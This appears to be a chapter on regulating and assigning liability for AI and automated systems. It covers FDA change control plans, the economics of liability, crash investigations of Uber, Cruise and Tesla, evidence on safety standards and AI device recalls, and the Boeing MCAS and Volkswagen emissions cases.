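A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which they submit with the original device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without seeking a new clearance.

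A plan has three parts. For the bleed detector, they might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model for other conventional CT scanners, with the same patients and purpose |
| Protocol | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release only if the model finds at least 90% of bleeds on every type of scanner, with 95% confidence |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could make results worse on older scanners, so test those too and keep the previous version available |

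The requirement to test "on every type of scanner" matters because a good average can hide poor results on one type. Suppose the retrained model finds 96% of bleeds on the new scanner but only 88% on the old one, and the test contains 450 bleeds from each. The average is 92%, enough to pass a test on the combined results. Hospitals with old scanners would then receive an update that nearly doubled their missed bleeds. Under the plan in the table, the manufacturer has to keep improving the model or, if the plan allows local updates, offer the new version only to hospitals with the new scanner.

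The plan should also compare every update with a fixed minimum or with the version that the FDA cleared. If it allows each update to be slightly worse than the previous one, the small losses can add up, as in the chain of tumour detectors, but within one product and much faster.

With a good plan, the manufacturer can respond to a new scanner in the time it takes to collect and test the data. Maintaining robustness this way suits learned components better than a single approval. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, systems that keep learning after sale don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned at the first one.

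Update rules can also leave faults in place. If a hospital buys a scanner with a new kind of detector, the update plan for conventional scanners doesn't cover it, and the manufacturer needs a new clearance. This is worth the expense if many hospitals use the scanner. But if a fault affects only a few patients with metal implants, the company may add a warning to the manual instead of fixing the model, even though its engineers know how, because clearance would cost more than the company would gain. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting plans include error correction for any group of patients, provided that results for other patients don't get worse.

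Such a plan might also work for driverless cars. A company could release software whenever it liked, as long as every version passed tests agreed with the regulator. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), warns that manufacturers may design cars to pass a fixed set of scenarios, and recommends updating and randomising them. It also recommends that companies report incidents so that others can learn from them. The incident in the Atlanta video could then have become a test for every later release by any company. But the tests would have caught the fault in Waymo's August release only if somebody had already thought to include a car that waits for a school bus and seems to be in its way.

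## Does holding people and companies to account make systems more robust?

Developers may not make a system more robust even when they know how, because they pay for the work while other people bear most of the harm from an accident. Liability makes developers pay for some of that harm. But court cases take years, and blame can fall on a person who had no power over the design. After two of the best-known self-driving car crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, engineers corrected the faults. They had detailed crash records to work from, and the companies had stopped driving on public roads in the meantime.

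### What a company will spend on safety

Economists describe the decision with a simple model. A company spends an amount x on safety, and its products then cause harm worth H(x) on average. More spending reduces the harm, but each extra pound achieves less than the one before. If the company bears a share s of the harm, it chooses the x that minimises

x + s × H(x)

The company therefore keeps spending on safety until another pound would save it less than a pound. If s is 1, it treats a worker's injury like any other cost of its own, and if s is 0, it spends nothing on safety, however cheap the improvement.

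Suppose a forklift maker is choosing safety measures for a fleet of 1,000 trucks, and each injury costs the victim £1 million. Each row of the table adds a measure to the row above. The last three columns give the company's total cost under different legal rules. All costs are in millions of pounds.

| Measures | Cost of measures | Injuries expected | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
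|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | **0** | 10 | 10 |
| Better training data | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Second camera | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | **6** |
| Lidar with its own brake | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Without liability, the company does nothing and ten workers get hurt. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that courts should require a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The second camera costs £2 million and prevents £3 million of injuries, so the company has to fit it. The lidar costs £4 million and prevents £1 million of injuries, so the company can leave it out and owes nothing to the three workers who still get hurt.

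Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury its trucks cause, however careful it was. It still chooses the second camera, but now it also compensates those three workers.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different engineering when the court knows less than the engineers. Suppose the engineers discover that £500,000 of retraining would prevent one more injury. Under strict liability, the company pays for the retraining because preventing the injury saves it £1 million. Under negligence, it has to pay only if a court could find out that the retraining was possible, and outsiders rarely know what more training would have achieved. Strict liability therefore seems to suit learned components better. But a warehouse may be less careful about cleaning the lenses if the manufacturer always pays, so courts often reduce the payment when somebody else was also careless.

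Both rules work less well when victims don't sue. If only one injured worker in three gets compensation, the company pays an average of about £333,000 per injury under strict liability. Better training data costs £250,000 for each injury it prevents, and the second camera costs £667,000, so the company would buy the data but not the camera. A start-up with £2 million in assets has even less reason to take care, because it can't lose more than that however many people its trucks injure.

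### Customers and insurers

A company can also lose orders because of an accident. If each injury costs the forklift maker £300,000 in lost sales, it will pay for better training data even if it isn't liable, but still not for the camera.

However, reputation depends on customers noticing the difference. A warehouse with ten trucks can expect 0.1 injuries from the worst version and 0.03 from the version with two cameras, so most warehouses would have no injuries with either. Published test results help, as they seem to have done with pedestrian braking in cars, but somebody has to run the tests. Also, the person at risk may be a pedestrian rather than a customer.

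An insurer that covers hundreds of warehouses can see differences between forklifts that a single customer can't, and it can charge more to insure the worse ones. But insurance can also weaken the maker's incentive to improve safety. If the maker pays the same premium whatever its record, the insurer bears the cost of the injuries, and the maker has the same incentive as in the "no liability" column.

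### Errors that nobody answers for

In the model, the company that pays is also able to fix the fault. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make it harder to identify such a party. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning.

One barrier to accountability is that many people contribute to a system. The forklift's detector might start as a general image model from a large technology company. A second company retrains it on warehouse images, and a third builds it into a truck. Any of the three might have caused the error. Contracts and licences may also protect some of them from liability.

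Another barrier is that people accept errors as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that achieves its promised 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its engineers can say that the model is within its expected error rate, even though somebody decided that this rate was good enough. If nobody accepts that excuse, the engineers can call the individual error a bug. Both excuses are harder to challenge when the model is opaque. Even the order of the training images can change a detector's performance surprisingly, so engineers can also blame chance.

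Cooper and colleagues argue that testing for robustness helps accountability because engineers have to define precisely how they expect a model to behave, which gives other people a standard to hold them to. But a statement about robustness doesn't settle who must put things right when the model falls short, and people can use a mathematical guarantee as one more excuse. Cooper and colleagues therefore favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm, which would give them a reason to take extraordinary care even if nobody could prove who was at fault.

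The argument fits the economic model well, but it is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure whether strict liability has made any system more robust. The closest it comes to evidence is the example of research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers could have dismissed unfair results as an unavoidable effect of biased data, but they developed training methods that cope with such data. The pressure to do this came largely from other researchers and critics, so the example is better evidence that clear expectations work than that lawsuits do.

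It may also be unclear who is best placed to prevent harm. If a truck hits a worker in a reflective vest, the developer, the truck's manufacturer and the warehouse could each have done something to prevent it. Making the manufacturer liable is reasonable because it can use its contracts to demand better work from the developer and set conditions for the warehouse. This works less well if the developer is a large technology company that won't negotiate.

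### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who takes the blame for a failure protects the technology's reputation instead of being protected.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored problems with the filters for weeks. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilots a set amount of time to take over, so if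 they then lose control, only the pilots are left to blame.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer took the blame. The technicians couldn't have known about the overdoses, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly when an accident becomes news immediately.

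Elish studies public perceptions of a few famous accidents and leaves legal liability aside. The operators also made real mistakes. But the idea matters for robustness because a company that can leave the blame with an operator bears a smaller share of the harm. This lowers s in the model, so the company has less reason to improve the machine.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 45 mph. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

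By the time the software detected that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer avoid it within its braking limits. Uber's engineers had designed the software not to make an emergency stop if braking would only reduce the force of a crash. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake. They relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone.

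The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive. It also listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, had no dedicated safety manager and rarely checked the videos of its operators. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal (2019). But prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

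Uber made these changes before it resumed testing in December 2018:

| At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|
| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing | It treats this as a possible goal |
| It lost an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object | It uses all earlier positions to predict the path |
| It did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable | It brakes to reduce the impact |
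| Volvo's emergency brake was off | The brake stays on, and Uber's radars use a different frequency to avoid interference |
| One operator, with few checks | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away |
| Tests at up to 45 mph | Tests at up to 25 mph, on a one-mile loop |

Uber then simulated the crash with its newer software. The simulated car recognised Herzberg at 88 metres, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and didn't hit her. This was a fairly easy test, because the engineers already knew exactly what had gone wrong, but it suggests that they could have fixed the problem earlier. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing the road where there was no marked crossing, so Uber could have learned that people do this before anyone died.

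Uber was under several kinds of pressure at once. It stopped testing the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber commissioned both an internal and an outside review, and federal investigators told the company about problems as they found them. The operator's conviction came almost five years after the software changes, so it can't have caused them.

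### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed an analysis with a California regulator in which the engineering firm Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on.

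Exponent found that the car moved a second time, making the accident worse, because its software misclassified the collision as one in which she had hit the car's side. After a side collision, the car was programmed to pull over so that it would be safely out of traffic. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't treat this as a place to stop. A camera captured her legs throughout, but the software didn't track them.

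Cruise changed the software and recalled 950 cars in November. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the rule of three, ruling out even the higher rate would take 30 million test miles without such a collision. No passenger could have noticed the danger, so Cruise had little reputational reason to look for it beforehand.

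The authorities punished Cruise for its reports about the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, but its representatives did not mention it. They played a video they expected to "speak for itself", but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Two written reports to NHTSA, one sent that day and the other ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a copy of the video it had requested.

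The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the officials in those meetings. However, in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record to influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

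Cruise's criminal fine was $500,000 and NHTSA imposed a separate penalty of $1.5 million, both small sums for a subsidiary of General Motors. California also suspended Cruise's driverless permit, which probably hurt the company much more. Within about three months of the crash, the chief executive and several other senior managers had left, and Cruise had created the post of chief safety officer.

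NHTSA also required Cruise to report its mileage, traffic violations and safety measurements, and to summarise important software updates. These reports might have exposed other faults, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, which left little time to find out.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

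In August 2025, a federal jury decided that McGee was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury put the harm at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the trial judge had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed, and no decision had been reported by early December.

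Tesla argues that McGee was solely to blame and that the car had no defect. Business groups support the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. That objection is serious if judges and juries end up designing cars. But a manufacturer that only had to match its competitors could ignore a cheap improvement as long as they did too.

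The economic model offers one way to think about the punitive damages, which would bring Tesla's total payment to nearly twice the harm that the jury found. If companies pay in only about half the cases where they should, doubling the payment in those cases gives them the same incentive as paying for the harm in every case. However, the jury wasn't making this calculation, and nobody knows how often companies pay when they should. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

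The verdict is hard to connect with any particular engineering change. It came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had already strengthened its checks on drivers' attention in a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation. The verdict may still influence other companies, especially how they describe systems that need constant supervision. It is less useful to an engineer deciding what to change, because the 33% figure doesn't identify the fault.

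### What engineers learn from records

Investigators can identify the fault from a good crash record. Exponent calculated that, to avoid the pedestrian, the Cruise car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, at the moment she landed in its lane. It braked 0.25 seconds before impact. Quicker braking might have made the impact less severe, but it would hardly have prevented it. To do better, the software would have needed to predict that a person hit in the next lane might land in front of the car. Engineers can make that prediction a requirement and test every later version against it.

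Incident reports can reveal patterns that a single crash can't. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including what happened before and afterwards. It investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two such reports and identifying two public videos or accounts. The agency also demanded Cruise's mileage, which it needed to calculate a rate.

An independent investigator can look beyond the person closest to the accident and the company's preferred explanation. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't assign blame, and the law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so engineers can speak to it with less fear that their words will cost their employer money. But the board can only recommend changes, and somebody else has to enforce them.

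### Does fear of liability keep companies silent?

A common objection to strict liability is that it gives companies a reason to hide problems. An engineer's memo that could help colleagues fix a weakness in a detector may also help a victim's lawyer, so a cautious company might discourage such memos or avoid tests that could produce bad results.

The objection has some force. Suppose a company would expect to pay £200,000 in claims if it reported an incident. If it says nothing, it has a 10% chance of being found out and having to pay both the claims and a penalty. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty exceeds £1.8 million. If automatic records raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed £200,000. Reliable records therefore reduce the need for very large penalties.

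Cruise's behaviour partly fits the objection. Its managers were so keen to show that a human driver had caused the first collision that they neglected to explain the second. But they were also worried about bad publicity, which would exist without any liability. In the Tesla case, the victims needed a lawsuit to get the evidence, because the company failed to produce crash data that the plaintiffs' side later recovered. Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the data were there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

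Lawmakers can protect some disclosures without cancelling liability for the harm. In American aviation, pilots who confidentially report an unintentional mistake to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for forklifts could collect reports of near misses from drivers and engineers, but reporting a fault should not exempt a manufacturer from compensating an injured worker.

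### Europe's new liability rules

The EU has chosen to make evidence easier to obtain through its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

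Several of its rules address the problems described above. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably true. The manufacturer can try to disprove these presumptions.

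The manufacturer also remains responsible for its software after the sale. It can be liable for an update that makes the forklift's detector worse, or for failing to supply an update that the forklift needs to stay safe. A company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, so an injured worker doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake.

The manufacturer pays only if the truck was defective, so this is not the pure strict liability of the table. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. After somebody has been hurt, a court would therefore still have to decide what counts as robust enough, such as whether a detector that misses one person in 1,000 is defective. A product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, but the EU's robustness requirements for AI in machinery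 may not apply until August 2028. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The directive doesn't cover claims that an operator used a sound product carelessly, for example by sending a truck into a cold store when nobody had tested it for those conditions. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who want to sue an operator therefore still depend on national rules, and may find it harder to get the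 truck's records from the warehouse than from the manufacturer.

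## Is there evidence that standards and regulation make systems safer?

There is some evidence, but little of it concerns software and even less concerns learned components. The best evidence comes from California workplaces, where random safety inspections reduced injuries by about 9%. Two studies of AI medical devices found more recalls among certain kinds of product, but neither could establish the cause. Boeing's 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official checks that should have stopped them. Approval also has drawbacks, and American regulators have relaxed the rules for some old, familiar medical devices without a clear rise in serious harm.

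### What it would mean for a standard to work

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, concludes that too little is known to say whether software standards such as DO-178C work. Aircraft software has an excellent safety record, and its developers usually follow such a standard, but Graydon and Holloway, who organised a workshop on the question in 2014, warn against crediting the standard for that record.

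A good safety record doesn't prove that a standard works, because developers who follow it may also be unusually careful, and their care could explain the record. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety either, because serious accidents are rare, committees revise the standards, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. A standard that suited older aircraft may also fail with more autonomous ones. Graydon and Holloway call relying on an untested standard an experiment, and an unplanned one unless somebody collects the data needed to determine the result.

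In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) came across more than 250 software standards but found no evidence that any of them improved products cost-effectively. They were more worried that the wording of most standards made it impossible to tell whether they did. In *Understanding safety engineering practice*, Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) still considered it an open question whether a design is safe because engineers followed a standard or because they cared enough to make it safe.

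Part of the difficulty is that "work" can mean several things. The table adapts four meanings from the NASA workshop to the forklift.

| A standard works if it... | What this might mean for the forklift |
|---|---|
| Limits the uncertainty about safety | A buyer can be confident that the truck misses at most one person in 1,000 |
| Prevents particular mistakes | Fewer teams forget to test reflective vests at night |
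| Makes developers more competent, or keeps out those who aren't | A firm without a safety engineer hires one or leaves the market |
| Gives certifiers a way to demand improvements | An assessor withholds approval until the maker adds a lidar |

A buyer cares most about the first meaning, which is also the hardest to test. The others are easier to study but provide weaker evidence. For example, a standard might ensure that every team considers reflective vests but still omit cold stores.

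Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without standards. This is plausible, but it was an opinion, not a finding. Even if they are right, standards may make systems safer by driving out weaker teams. Suppose 80 strong teams each leave one dangerous fault in their product and 20 weak teams each leave ten. The average is 2.8 faults per product. If a standard drives out the weak teams and has no effect on the strong ones, the average falls to one.

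Even a vague standard may also lead to safer designs by letting assessors refuse approval, provided they can tell which designs are safer. And the best teams may have learned some of their good habits from standards, so their behaviour shortly after losing a standard would be little evidence of how teams would develop without one.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices offer more data than aircraft because there are hundreds of AI products and a public database of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against that database. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recall events, and 43.4% of those events happened within a year of the device's clearance. That is about double the rate earlier research had found for all devices cleared through 510(k), the route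 that compares a new device with an earlier product.

The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not devices, and some devices had many recalls. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues also counted each recall number once for every device it covered, so one fault in software shared by five devices could count five times.

They then looked for characteristics associated with recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the probability that a recall happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of those without it would be. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for other devices (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest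 that investors may push these companies to launch too soon.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give reason for more caution in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They studied the same 903 devices as the analysis that Hayes reported. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers took other features into account. They estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% probability of being recalled within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures.

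Devices whose public records didn't show whether there had been a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. That is a low threshold, but with only 43 recalls, a stricter one might have missed a real effect.

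The clearest difference was between software sold alone, of which manufacturers had recalled 2.1%, and software sold with hardware, such as a scanner, of which they had recalled 12.1%. This difference could mislead. For example, suppose the recall rate is 12% for devices with hardware and 2% for software-only devices, whether or not they were clinically studied.

| | Devices with hardware | Software only | Recalls | Recall rate |
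|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study | 200 | 100 | 26 | 8.7% |
| Clinical study | 100 | 500 | 22 | 3.7% |

The devices without a study would have more than twice the recall rate of those with one, simply because more of them contain hardware. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for the number of units sold or for hardware, which had the largest reliable effect in Ren and colleagues' study. Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware, but not for the type of company, which had the largest reliable effect in Lee and colleagues' study.

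A recall is also an odd measure of safety. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that a recall removes or corrects a product the FDA considers in breach of the law, and that companies start nearly all recalls themselves. Of the 162 AI device recalls they examined, 46% had a recorded cause in software. Others involved materials or manufacturing, and in 23% the company was still investigating. Many recalls therefore provide no evidence about the learned component.

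Recalls also depend on somebody finding the fault. Suppose two manufacturers sell equally poor bleed detectors. One checks its results in hospitals, discovers the missed bleeds and issues a recall. The other never checks, so it has the better recall record. Publicly traded companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units in the study by Lee and colleagues, and a product with thousands of users gives people more chances to notice a problem.

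Harm to patients would be a better measure, but the data on it are worse. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, reports from hospitals and manufacturers show that AI devices can be involved in harm but not how often this happens. Researchers who analysed 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three, HealthDay (2026) reports.

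The two recall studies also had no unregulated comparison group, because every device had passed through the FDA. If missing validation does cause recalls, regulators have a reason to require more validation. But that wouldn't show what manufacturers would do without a regulator.

### Random inspections and voluntary certificates

Research on workplace safety comes closer to isolating the effect of rules. California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, the inspected employers should have been no more careful beforehand than the others.

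Levine and colleagues found that injury rates at inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no evidence that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. This is good evidence that enforcing safety rules can prevent injuries. It may not carry over to learned components, because a fault such as a detector missing people who crouch isn't visible to an inspector the way a missing guard rail is.

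Companies choose whether to follow a voluntary standard, so researchers have to separate the standard's effect from the quality of the companies that follow it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how their injuries changed over time.

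Viswanathan and colleagues found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by an estimated 20%. To see how these effects can be separated, suppose a workplace has 10 injuries a year before certification and 7 afterwards, while a matched workplace without certification goes from 12 to 10.5. The certified workplace was safer even before certification. The other workplace improved by 12.5%, and the same improvement would have brought the certified one down to 8.75 injuries. It had 7, which is 20% lower.

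The estimate could still be too high if managers tend to seek a certificate when they are already planning improvements. But it is a useful answer to critics of standards that only regulate process, because OHSAS 18001 seems to reduce injuries even though it only specifies procedures and sets no target injury rate.

### Boeing and the limits of delegated checks

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS had no learned component and did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous.

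Testing the code against its requirements could not have revealed this. Graydon and Holloway had warned years earlier that correct software is not necessarily safe. DO-178C depends on somebody having already derived suitable requirements from a safety analysis of the aircraft. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command, which made a failure seem less severe and backup less necessary. The runway-sign detector discussed earlier depends on a similar assumption that pilots will be attentive.

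The FAA is supposed to question such assumptions, but it lets Boeing's own employees carry out many of its checks. The Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the OIG, reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model of aircraft. The auditors also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give enough independence to the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

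Delegation was only one of the problems. A congressional committee found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Having more government engineers would not have helped if their managers had ignored their advice.

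Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer knows its product best and the FAA cannot repeat every test. It is even harder to avoid with learned components, whose developers may be the only people who know what is in the training data. The regulator can leave the tests to the company, but it needs to understand the safety argument well enough to spot a bad assumption. Although the FAA failed to prevent the fault, it was able to make Boeing correct it after the crashes by keeping the aircraft grounded until the company made changes, including one that gave MCAS data from two sensors.

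The FAA also took over the final check of each new 737 MAX in 2019. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency returned this task to Boeing in July 2026, after the two had done the checks in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare inspectors, because both see similar aircraft. But similar findings could also mean that both missed the same faults, and Boeing may have checked more carefully because it knew the FAA was watching. The checks also look for defects in individual aircraft, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design. The inspector general is now examining how the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

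### Volkswagen and the test that cars could recognise

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars designed to meet American emissions limits only during testing. The tests take place on rollers in a laboratory and follow a published pattern of speeds. The cars' software recognised the test from clues such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It ran the emission controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

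Repeating the official emissions test could not expose Volkswagen's deceptive software. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, depending on the car and the route, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to a $2.8 billion fine.

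Volkswagen's cars could meet the emissions limit in the laboratory, so the company had at least some of the engineering it needed, but it chose not to use that engineering where nobody was measuring. This suggests that a rule's failure to achieve its purpose does not necessarily show that the company would have behaved better without the rule.

Something similar can happen with learned components without any dishonesty. If a forklift maker trains its detector on images of the official test hall, the model may become very good at detecting the test dummy under that hall's lighting. The Honda in the insurers' tests had earned a good rating with a dummy in ordinary clothes, yet did not slow for one with reflective strips. Nothing suggests that Honda cheated, but its customers could easily have assumed the rating covered more than it did.

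The ITF recommends varying the test scenes. Regulators can also keep some scenes secret and test products after they go on sale. In 2017, the EU began requiring on-road emissions tests for new car models. These tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests because traffic and weather vary, so manufacturers have more grounds for disputing a bad result.

### What approval costs

A regulator that catches dangerous products may still do harm by delaying good ones. Suppose a regulator takes ten months to review each of 20 new safety devices. Nineteen would each prevent 12 injuries a year. The other has a fault and would cause 300 injuries before anybody withdrew it. The delay allows 190 injuries that the good devices would have prevented, so the review reduces injuries overall only if its chance of catching the faulty device is above about 63%. The public might never find out about the harm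 from the delay, because nobody can identify the people a delayed device would have protected.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides the best evidence on the trade-off. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of medical device into a class with lighter rules. Rogers compared these types with similar ones whose rules had not changed at the time.

| | From strict to moderate rules | From moderate to minimal rules |
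|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| New firms entering the market | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down 61–71% |

In the first group, patent filings and applications to the FDA also rose by 140% to 315%. Applications from the firms with the least experience of FDA procedures rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Not knowing how to deal with the regulator seems to have been a large obstacle in itself.

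Rogers attributes the surprising improvement in safety under minimal rules largely to liability. Under the moderate rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied. Once those rules were gone, it lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy, improved more than small ones. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another group in 2015, neither the manufacturers' liability nor safety changed.

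If Rogers is right, these firms became safer because courts put more pressure on them than the regulator had. That would support replacing some approval procedures with liability, but not removing outside pressure altogether.

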